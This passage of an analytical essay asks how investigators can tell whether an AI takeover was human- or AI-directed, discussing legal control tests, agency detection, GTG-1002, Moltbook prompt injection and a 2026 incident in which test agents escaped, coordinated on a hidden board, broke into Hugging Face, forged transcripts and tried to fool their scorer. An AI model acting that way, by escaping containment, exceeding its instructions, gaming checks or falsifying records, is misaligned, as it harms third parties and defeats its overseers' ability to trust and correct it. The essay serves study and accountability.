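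Shared infrastructure by itself is weak evidence of a common plan, because banks and ports openly rent computers from the same few companies. A link that no contract explains, such as the unsanctioned message board that agents used in the Hugging Face attack, is more suspicious. Such a board would show that the agents were in contact, but not that they had a plan.

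## When AI systems carry out a plan, how can we tell whose plan it is?

Suppose investigators of the invented case have proved that the payment, freight and dispatch agents followed a common plan, dividing up the work and punishing banks that restored manual control. The plan could still have come from the agents or from people using them. To find out, investigators can look at who set the goal, who could have stopped the agents, and whose change of mind would have changed what the agents did.

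### Setting the goal, stopping the agents, changing course

When human workers carry out a plan, the same person usually chooses the goal, can stop the work, and can change it. For example, someone who hires a builder chooses the house, can cancel the contract, and can get a different kitchen by asking for one. With AI agents, these roles may not all belong to one person.

Suppose a director at a software supplier tells the payment agents in month one to make themselves impossible to replace, then dies in month four. The takeover is still human-directed because its goal came from her, even though no living person is directing it. Investigators looking only for someone currently in command would find no one and might wrongly blame the agents.

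The power to stop an agent is the weakest evidence of whose plan it is carrying out. An electricity company could stop most AI systems by cutting power to the data centres they run in, but it directs none of them. Losing the power to stop an agent doesn't make the plan someone else's either, just as an arsonist is still the source of a fire that nobody can put out. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The dead director's agents might fit that definition, but she is still the source of their goal.

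It is more useful to ask whose change of mind would change the plan, because investigators can sometimes observe this. If the agents drop a shipping contract soon after one manager loses interest in it, and ignore everyone else's wishes, they are probably working for that manager. But two plotters might each be ready to carry on without the other, and then neither one's change of mind would make a difference. Agents can also influence the people who direct them. A minister who gets all her briefings from an AI agent may change her mind because the briefings changed. Her orders and the agent's actions would then match, and investigators would have to check which came first.

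### Legal tests for acts done through others

International courts have faced a similar problem with states that act through rebels and militias. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras were not American acts, even though the United States had financed, trained and armed these rebels and helped them choose targets. The abuses would have counted as American acts only if the United States had **effective control** of the particular operations in which they took place.

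In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser standard, **overall control**. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group and helps plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it didn't order each act. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. The tribunal was deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use overall control to decide when a state is responsible for a group's acts.

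Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, covers a person or group that carries out the conduct in question on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, any one of which is enough.

These tests can give different answers about the same AI agents. Suppose a ministry pays for the payment agents and helps to plan where they expand. The agents then freeze the accounts of 200 opposition politicians without an order from any official. The ministry probably isn't responsible under the effective control test, because it didn't control that operation. It probably is responsible under the overall control test, provided that the agents count as an organised group. Under Article 8, an order to freeze the accounts would make the ministry responsible, but without one the International Court of Justice would apply the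 effective control test.

The effective control test works badly for AI agents because people delegate to them to avoid supervising each operation. A government could give capable agents a broad goal and control none of the operations that followed. It could also have trained a secret loyalty into them a year earlier and never sent an instruction.

The overall control test has a different weakness, which is that it assumes a group has a hierarchy, so that whoever controls the leaders also controls the members. A thousand copies of one model have no leader, so a court might treat them as unorganised individuals and look for instructions given to each one. Yet whoever can retrain the model can change all thousand at once, and so has more control over them than most generals have over their troops. The test can also lead a court to blame the wrong party. If the agents had secretly pursued their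 own goal while the ministry funded them and planned their expansion, the ministry would still count as having overall control.

Article 8 is about persons, and an AI agent isn't one. A lawyer could argue that the agent is equipment, so a state using it acts directly, as it does when it fires a missile. That makes sense if a person chose the target, but it doesn't help when the agent chose its own.

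The law also has no verdict that holds an AI system responsible. A court that clears one state leaves open whether another state, a company, the agents or nobody was behind the plan. A finding against a state can also mislead, because under Article 11 of the same articles, a state becomes responsible for conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own. A government that welcomed the takeover in month 18 and claimed it as policy could therefore be legally responsible for a plan it had never heard of in month one.

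### Is there an agent here at all?

An AI-directed takeover requires AI systems that pursue goals, and researchers have proposed formal ways to check whether a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe got wider.

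Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it goes right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it goes left. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

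Experimenters can also separate ends from means by making the cheese equally easy to get from any square and then changing how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The earlier test of paying wages through another channel works the same way, because the payment agent no longer needs its access for the task that was supposed to justify it.

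This approach requires experiments in which investigators change what the system's actions achieve, let the system find out, and watch what it does next. They could do this with copies of a payment agent in a simulated bank, but not with old logs alone. Kenton and colleagues also point out several limits, three of which matter a great deal for attribution.

One complication is that some systems can't learn. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. On this definition, the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Most trained AI policies can't adapt once training stops either. So a payment agent that fails the test might still be part of a goal-directed system if its supplier retrains it every week.

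The method also merges agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot assistant that both wanted the same outcome, it labelled all their decisions as belonging to one agent. It would likewise treat a plotter and a perfectly loyal AI system as one agent, when investigators need to tell them apart.

Finally, the answer depends on what investigators include in their model. If they leave out a real decision, the method mislabels its effects as decisions. Investigators who didn't know about the director at the software supplier could conclude that the decisions began with the payment agents.

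Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need only a record of what a system observed and did. They start from the idea that one can describe any physical system either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to inputs. They work out how well each description predicts the record and combine the results with Bayes' rule:

*P(agent | record) = w × P(record | agent) ÷ [w × P(record | agent) + (1 − w) × P(record | device)]*

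Here *w* is the probability of "agent" before anyone looks at the record. In a simplified, invented example, a payment agent chooses between four routes 20 times. The goal "keep control of settlement" predicts 18 of the choices correctly, and a mechanical rule based on the previous transfer predicts 14. To allow for some randomness, both descriptions give the predicted route an 85% chance and each other route 5%. Each extra correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the agent description by 17, so four of them favour it by about 83,500 to 1. That ratio is too high if investigators searched 10,000 candidate goals but only ten candidate rules. Spreading the initial belief evenly over the candidates of each kind reduces it to about 84 to 1.

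Kenton and colleagues object that this approach relies only on what a system actually did, so it can mistake the lucky rock for an agent. It also works poorly when a system has very few possible actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds, which are simulated boards of squares. Even if it worked on a bank, it wouldn't show whose goal the system was pursuing, because obedient and rebellious servants are equally easy to describe as agents.

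Investigators could get closer to that by also experimenting on the supposed principal. If he cooperated, they could have him send the payment agents a new, harmless wish, such as a preference for one port over another. Agents that acted for him should respond to it, but not to the same wish from a stranger. If they didn't respond to him, he might have lost control of them or never had it.

### GTG-1002: mostly machine labour, human decisions

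The best-documented example of people directing AI agents in a serious attack is GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected it in mid-September and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

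Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators picked the targets, approved the step from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

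So the plan was human, even though people did little of the work. The operators set the goal, could have stopped the attack at each approval, and could have redirected Claude by naming a different target. Claude may not have had the information to recognise the plan, because the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and their software split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. An investigator who read only one session could have taken it for an ordinary security test.

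Anthropic had good evidence that people directed the attack because the operators' prompts went through its own service. It cites the speed and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations a second, as proof that the AI was working autonomously. The speed shows that a machine did the work, but not whose idea it was, because a person can start such a fast attack with one sentence.

The claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible is harder to assess. SecureWorld (2025), a security trade publication, reported that Anthropic made the claim with "high confidence". Anthropic's report describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and says the group apparently handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. An intelligence service would fit that description, but so might a criminal contractor. Nothing in the description points to China in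 particular, and Anthropic doesn't say what other evidence does.

Critics also complained that the report contains no internet addresses, domain names, file fingerprints or sample commands, which security companies usually publish so that others can search for the same attackers. Anthropic did share information with the authorities and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check its work, but the public can't. It seems reasonable to accept that people directed the attack, since that claim rests on records Anthropic was well placed to read, and to treat the naming of China as a judgement that nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed.

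The records that AI agents keep may also be unreliable. In this campaign, Claude automatically wrote the attackers' documentation, but it often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. An investigator who seized those files would have a detailed but partly false history of the attack.

### Moltbook: apparent machine plots, human promoters

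On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, agents appeared to found a religion, declare humanity obsolete and discuss languages that people couldn't read. Reason (2026) reported findings by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, that one famous post proposing private communication may never have existed and that two others about secrecy were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps.

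Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from autonomous activity by timing. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person who tells an agent to post right away breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

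Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 15% looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

One problem with these figures is that the method Li describes discards only gaps shorter than a second, so it includes the gap left when a security breach closed the forum from 31 January to 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, that one long gap would give it a coefficient of about 1.5 for a 44-hour shutdown or 1.9 for a 68-hour one. Either way, a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced.

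The same gap may distort Li's main check. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. According to Li, people had to log their agents in again, and those who were actively prompting them did so first. But any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after the restart would have the long gap in its record, and that alone would make it look irregular. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

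Better timing data would still only show who triggered a post. Each agent has a file that defines its personality. An operator can ask for anti-human manifestos in that file and leave the agent to post them on schedule. Li acknowledges that an operator could similarly have an agent post advertising at regular intervals.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, analysed about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days. According to Li, the institute called attributing posts to people or AI "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thinks better methods can solve this problem. Li may be right, but the timing results don't establish that yet, and Stewart's tracing of individual accounts is more convincing evidence about the posts it covers.

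### Records that link an agent to a principal

To name a principal, investigators usually need several records that together connect an action to a person. They might match a transfer to an agent's login, the login to a rented computer, the computer to a bank account, and the account to its owner. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time.

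**Credentials**, such as passwords and access keys, show which account acted. They are weaker evidence of who was behind the action if others could have used them. On the forum Moltbook, the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database containing the keys of about 1.5 million agents that belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Until the forum reset the keys, an agent's name on a post was therefore almost no evidence that the agent had written it.

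Knowing which model was used helps identify the developer but rarely the user, since millions of people may use the same model. It helps most when the model runs on its developer's servers, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, because the developer may then have the prompts. If anyone can download the model, there may be no record of them.

Compute logs from a cloud company show which account ran which machines, and when. They are valuable because neither the agent nor its principal normally controls them. But they don't show what a job was for.

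The earliest **payments** are the most informative. An agent may pay its own later bills, but someone else or another agent must have paid for the machine on which it first ran. Investigators can trace payments back from there until they reach a human or run out of records.

**Agent identifiers** would make it easier to tell whose plan an AI system is carrying out. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's registration. Other parties could then look up information about the instance, and investigators would know whom to contact about it. Plotters have no reason to register honestly, but if banks refused to deal with unregistered agents, the plotters would have to steal or buy an identifier, which would leave a trace.

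Even complete and accurate records can lead investigators to an innocent owner. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that another person's agent will read, and the agent follows them. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports such manipulation attempts in more than 2% of the content on the forum Moltbook. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, one malicious actor accounted for most of the prompt injection that researchers observed there. The Decoder describes a separate experiment in which researchers posted coordinated content on the forum and got hundreds of agents around the world to fetch outside material. The agents' owners had not asked them to do this. Investigators therefore need to know what an agent had read before it acted, as well as who owned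 it.

### Deliberate misdirection

**Blaming the AI** is an obvious defence for people caught directing a takeover. A tribunal in British Columbia has already heard a modest version of it. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline later argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and in 2024 it rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay. That case was about a few hundred dollars, and people facing prison would have much more reason to try the argument.

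Plotters could prepare to blame a takeover on the AI by choosing a model known for erratic behaviour and giving it vague orders and wide permissions. Investigators can test this alibi by running fresh copies of the model with only the instructions the accused admit giving. If none of 1,000 copies tries to take over the payment system, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The alibi is then unlikely if the accused ran a single agent, but more plausible if they ran 10,000, because a rate of one in 3,000 would still produce about three rogue agents.

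The accused's response to the trouble, once they noticed it, is also evidence. Most people whose agent had really gone rogue would try to stop it, warn others and preserve the logs. Someone who deleted the logs and let the agent run would need a good explanation, though a company might do the same to hide its negligence.

**AI systems can also pose as people.** In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, its GPT-4 model asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Human testers had set the task that the lie served, so it isn't evidence of a machine's own plan. But an agent with such a plan could also sign emails as a manager, or work only during office hours to look human. Li's timing method and the search for working patterns described earlier would both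 be easy to fool this way. Records from outside the computer system are harder for an agent to fake. For example, if the manager was in surgery when her emails approved a contract, someone or something else wrote them.

**False flags**, acts staged so that someone else is blamed, are an old problem in cyberattacks. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The malware contained a record of the tools used to build it, which matched earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record didn't fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had copied it in. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

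The forgers made a technical mistake, and capable AI could help others avoid it. A model can imitate a group's coding style, language and working hours far more easily than a team of people can, so investigators should give those clues less weight than they used to. A plotter could also forge evidence against AI systems, for example by filling a hidden message board with conversations in which payment agents appear to plan a takeover. The plotter would find it much harder to make the forgery agree with records held by a cloud company, a card issuer and a foreign port, because that would require access to all three.

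## What did investigators get right and wrong in the 2026 Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to. Over the next six weeks, investigators changed their account of who had done it, how many agents had taken part and what the agents wanted. The later accounts rest on much better records, so we can use them to check the early conclusions.

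### An attacker with no known owner

Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, based on more than 17,000 recorded events spread over many short-lived computing environments. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a later talk by co-founder Thomas Wolf, adds that some of the attempts looked clumsy, but so many ran in parallel that the security team soon ruled out an ordinary human attack.

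The company didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them. It suggested that they used either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggestions were wrong. The company assumed that someone had obtained a model to carry out the attack, and overlooked the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

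Hugging Face had good evidence that machines had carried out the attack. It also said that an AI system had directed the attack from start to finish, which turned out to be right, but its logs could hardly have shown that. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign had also run at machine speed, but under human direction, and a person who ordered this attack would have left much the same traces on Hugging Face's servers.

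### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network and linked it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, nothing connected this activity to Hugging Face at the time. The flagged activity played no part in the attack, and OpenAI found its own role while investigating something else.

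The connection came on 20 July from three matches between the two companies' records:

- OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they reported this, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them.
- The network name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
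- So had the same outside account.

The first match, of credentials, was weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the credentials that the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. OpenAI says only that this match made it possible that the companies were investigating one incident. The server name and the shared account are much harder to explain by coincidence. Neither company could have made the comparison alone, because each held half of the records. The programmer Simon Willison, who reconstructed the timeline from a talk by OpenAI, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for the revocation of credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

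On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test, with their usual refusals of hacking requests reduced. This was correct, but several other details in the announcement have not held up. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, first and then "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later OpenAI said the second model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and as the main driver of the attack. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

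The July announcement also said that Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Hugging Face did lock out the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the agents in contact with one another had already gone quiet. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Nobody has publicly identified that process.

### From one agent to a population

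In late July, Hugging Face still wrote about "the agent". In its technical timeline of 27 July, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It had recovered some of the attacker's logs from an outside machine the attacker used as a base, and matched them to its platform's records. From these, it could tell in detail what happened on its servers, but not how many separate agents were behind the attack.

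The larger number came from an outside investigation by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

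OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. In each task, the agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text, called the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. On 8 July one agent decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and left a request for help there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages in the store. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

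One of them became an important coordinator. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing allowance, and the founder passed its notes on to this agent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack, though, and this one seems to have stopped pursuing it when the search turned up nothing it could use.

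The agents also had trouble identifying one another, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 had published keys by the end of that day, but one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

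### Stealing answers or understanding the scorer

Hugging Face and OpenAI both said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. This was a reasonable inference from what the agents had taken. Apart from some records of search queries, the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test.

The transcripts point to a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal one. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades the test, would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show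 this. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model could give an agent more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
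| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' runs. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's run might contain both a solution and clues to the scoring. The July account was therefore more incomplete than false. It went wrong because an agent looking for answers would have opened the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer. The difference showed only in what the agents had written to themselves and one another, and Hugging Face had little of that.

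A second judgement from July looks worse. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. She cited a Hugging Face employee who noticed that every destructive command to the company's cloud services had been a simulation, and concluded that the agent wasn't trying to break things. He may well have been right, but it doesn't follow that the agents thought they were allowed to be there. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and in the transcripts they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered telling a human, but none of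 them did.

### How far the August findings can be trusted

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how OpenAI handled its own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so many other passages appear only as paraphrases. The investigators say the report notes any other removal that mattered to their conclusions.

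Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted computing credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. They also admit that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is a good reason to give more weight to their counts and quotations than to the report's tone.

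The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and made errors they didn't catch for some time. They saw no sign of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. Hugging Face had also used AI to analyse its logs. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands, then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

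Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. The forgeries that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to notice. Cotra has said that the team discovered the tampering only on its second-to-last day. If the investigation had lasted two days, as originally planned, the team might have treated the transcripts as accurate.

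The records seem to have good coverage. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to its author, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. But both sets of records came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's logs are a partial check because the company collected them itself, though OpenAI also contributed to the report on them.

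It also helped investigators that the agents hardly tried to deceive people. They tampered with transcripts to fool the scorer and often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but their reasoning about how to avoid being caught by humans was rare and weak. Agents hiding a takeover from investigators would presumably not discuss it on one central board, in messages that show who is asking whom for what.

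### Whose plan was it?

The agents had a common plan for the test and the attack. They shared the aim of beating the scorer, divided the work and adjusted to one another. They also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing proposals. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

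Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, in order to learn something that would help the others. This is better evidence of a plan than the number of agents, since 700 agents with similar tasks might have made the same choice separately. Competition lawyers look for similar evidence of collusion, in the form of steps that would hurt a firm if it acted alone. But some of the agents who volunteered had less to lose than it seems, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and other agents reminded them of this when pressing them to go ahead.

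It is harder to say how far the messages themselves produced the plan. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, so they might have behaved alike without any contact. The board's history contains signs of both shared training and communication. Two agents each had the idea of setting up a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first, which looks like a result of shared training. About eight hours after the second mailbox appeared, another agent looked at a newer mailbox on the board and deliberately copied the idea.

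Messages on the board probably explain most of the rush to attack. The share of active agents on the board who were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. But the investigators analysed only agents that had used the board at some point, so we can't tell how many agents that never found it would have tried something similar alone.

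The agents came up with the plan to attack. People had set the original goal of passing the test and had explicitly ruled out most ways of reaching it. An OpenAI employee could have ended the attack by stopping the test, but nobody at the company knew it was happening. None of the legal tests of control over an armed group would easily fit this case, because OpenAI owned and ran the agents but did not choose or approve what they did to Hugging Face.

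People did create the conditions for the attack. OpenAI switched off safeguards for the test, unintentionally gave the agents impossible tasks, connected them all to one package store and let many of them run for days. It had also trained the prototype while agents already had an unplanned message board and a way onto the internet. That may have taught the prototype to look for both, but the August investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

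### The dispute over "going rogue"

News reports quickly settled on the phrase "went rogue." The day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the idea to the company, although the announcement does not use the word "rogue."

Critics of the phrase mostly object that it draws attention away from OpenAI's decisions. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues that a model whose developer has removed its safeguards is better described as off the leash. The essay also notes that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On those figures, the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one, which strongly supports the view that impossible tasks set off the trouble. The essay adds that the "1,200 agents" were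 essentially one model run 1,200 times, so a single flaw can recur in every run.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes such a system as a program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The model produces plausible text, and stealing the answers is a plausible response to a hacking puzzle, even though any junior engineer would know that it defeats the purpose. Newport compares running this loop unsupervised for days to strapping a garden trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, it would be odd to say that the dog had gone rogue when the owner was negligent.

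Ahmed (2026) argues in *Going rogue* that the phrase is convenient for AI companies, because people seem less responsible if the public thinks of the agents as autonomous. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of a separate incident at Anthropic that the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. That description would fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents there often acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions.

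Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the case as a serious warning. Six months earlier, the cheating that companies reported typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In this case, more than a thousand agents worked for days on shared projects, and some gave up their own tasks to help. She says that, compared with the earlier cases, this one feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks agents may soon be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and that the next group might hide too well for anyone to get another warning this clear.

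That last comparison is an impression that nobody can measure. Cotra's claims about what the agents did are better supported. Newport's dog analogy explains how one system could blunder into a neighbour's property, but it doesn't fit hundreds of agents that assigned each other work, recruited volunteers and handed over their notes. The agents also responded to results as one would expect of systems with a goal. For example, the coordinator gave up on Hugging Face after finding nothing useful there. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which is consistent with a shared plan because copying is one way AI systems could come to share one.

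The critics are right that OpenAI bears responsibility, and Cotra's reading is compatible with that. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors haven't charged the company under US computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. A reader replied that this looked more like recklessness than intent, and that the law was not written for it. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. "Going rogue" is a bad phrase mainly because it treats who planned the attack and who should answer for it as the same question.

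### Earlier warnings and the delay in understanding them

OpenAI had seen some of this behavior before July. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking whether another agent had a file it needed, and other agents soon started leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and around the same time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

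On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. Staff identified the cause correctly but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They then replaced the store and fixed the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

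The discovery on 20 July that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked another company came 69 days after the first note. Different teams had seen the agents' acts for much of that time, but they judged each one separately and treated it as a technical fault. A diffuse takeover would be even easier to miss, because its steps would be spread over many organisations that don't share their records.

Newer allegations suggest the case was not isolated. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80. The incidents listed include some involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. No court has tested these claims, and the higher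 figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

The complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California argues more broadly that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. If a court agreed, OpenAI would be responsible for the attack even though the agents came up with the plan.

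### Why this was not a takeover

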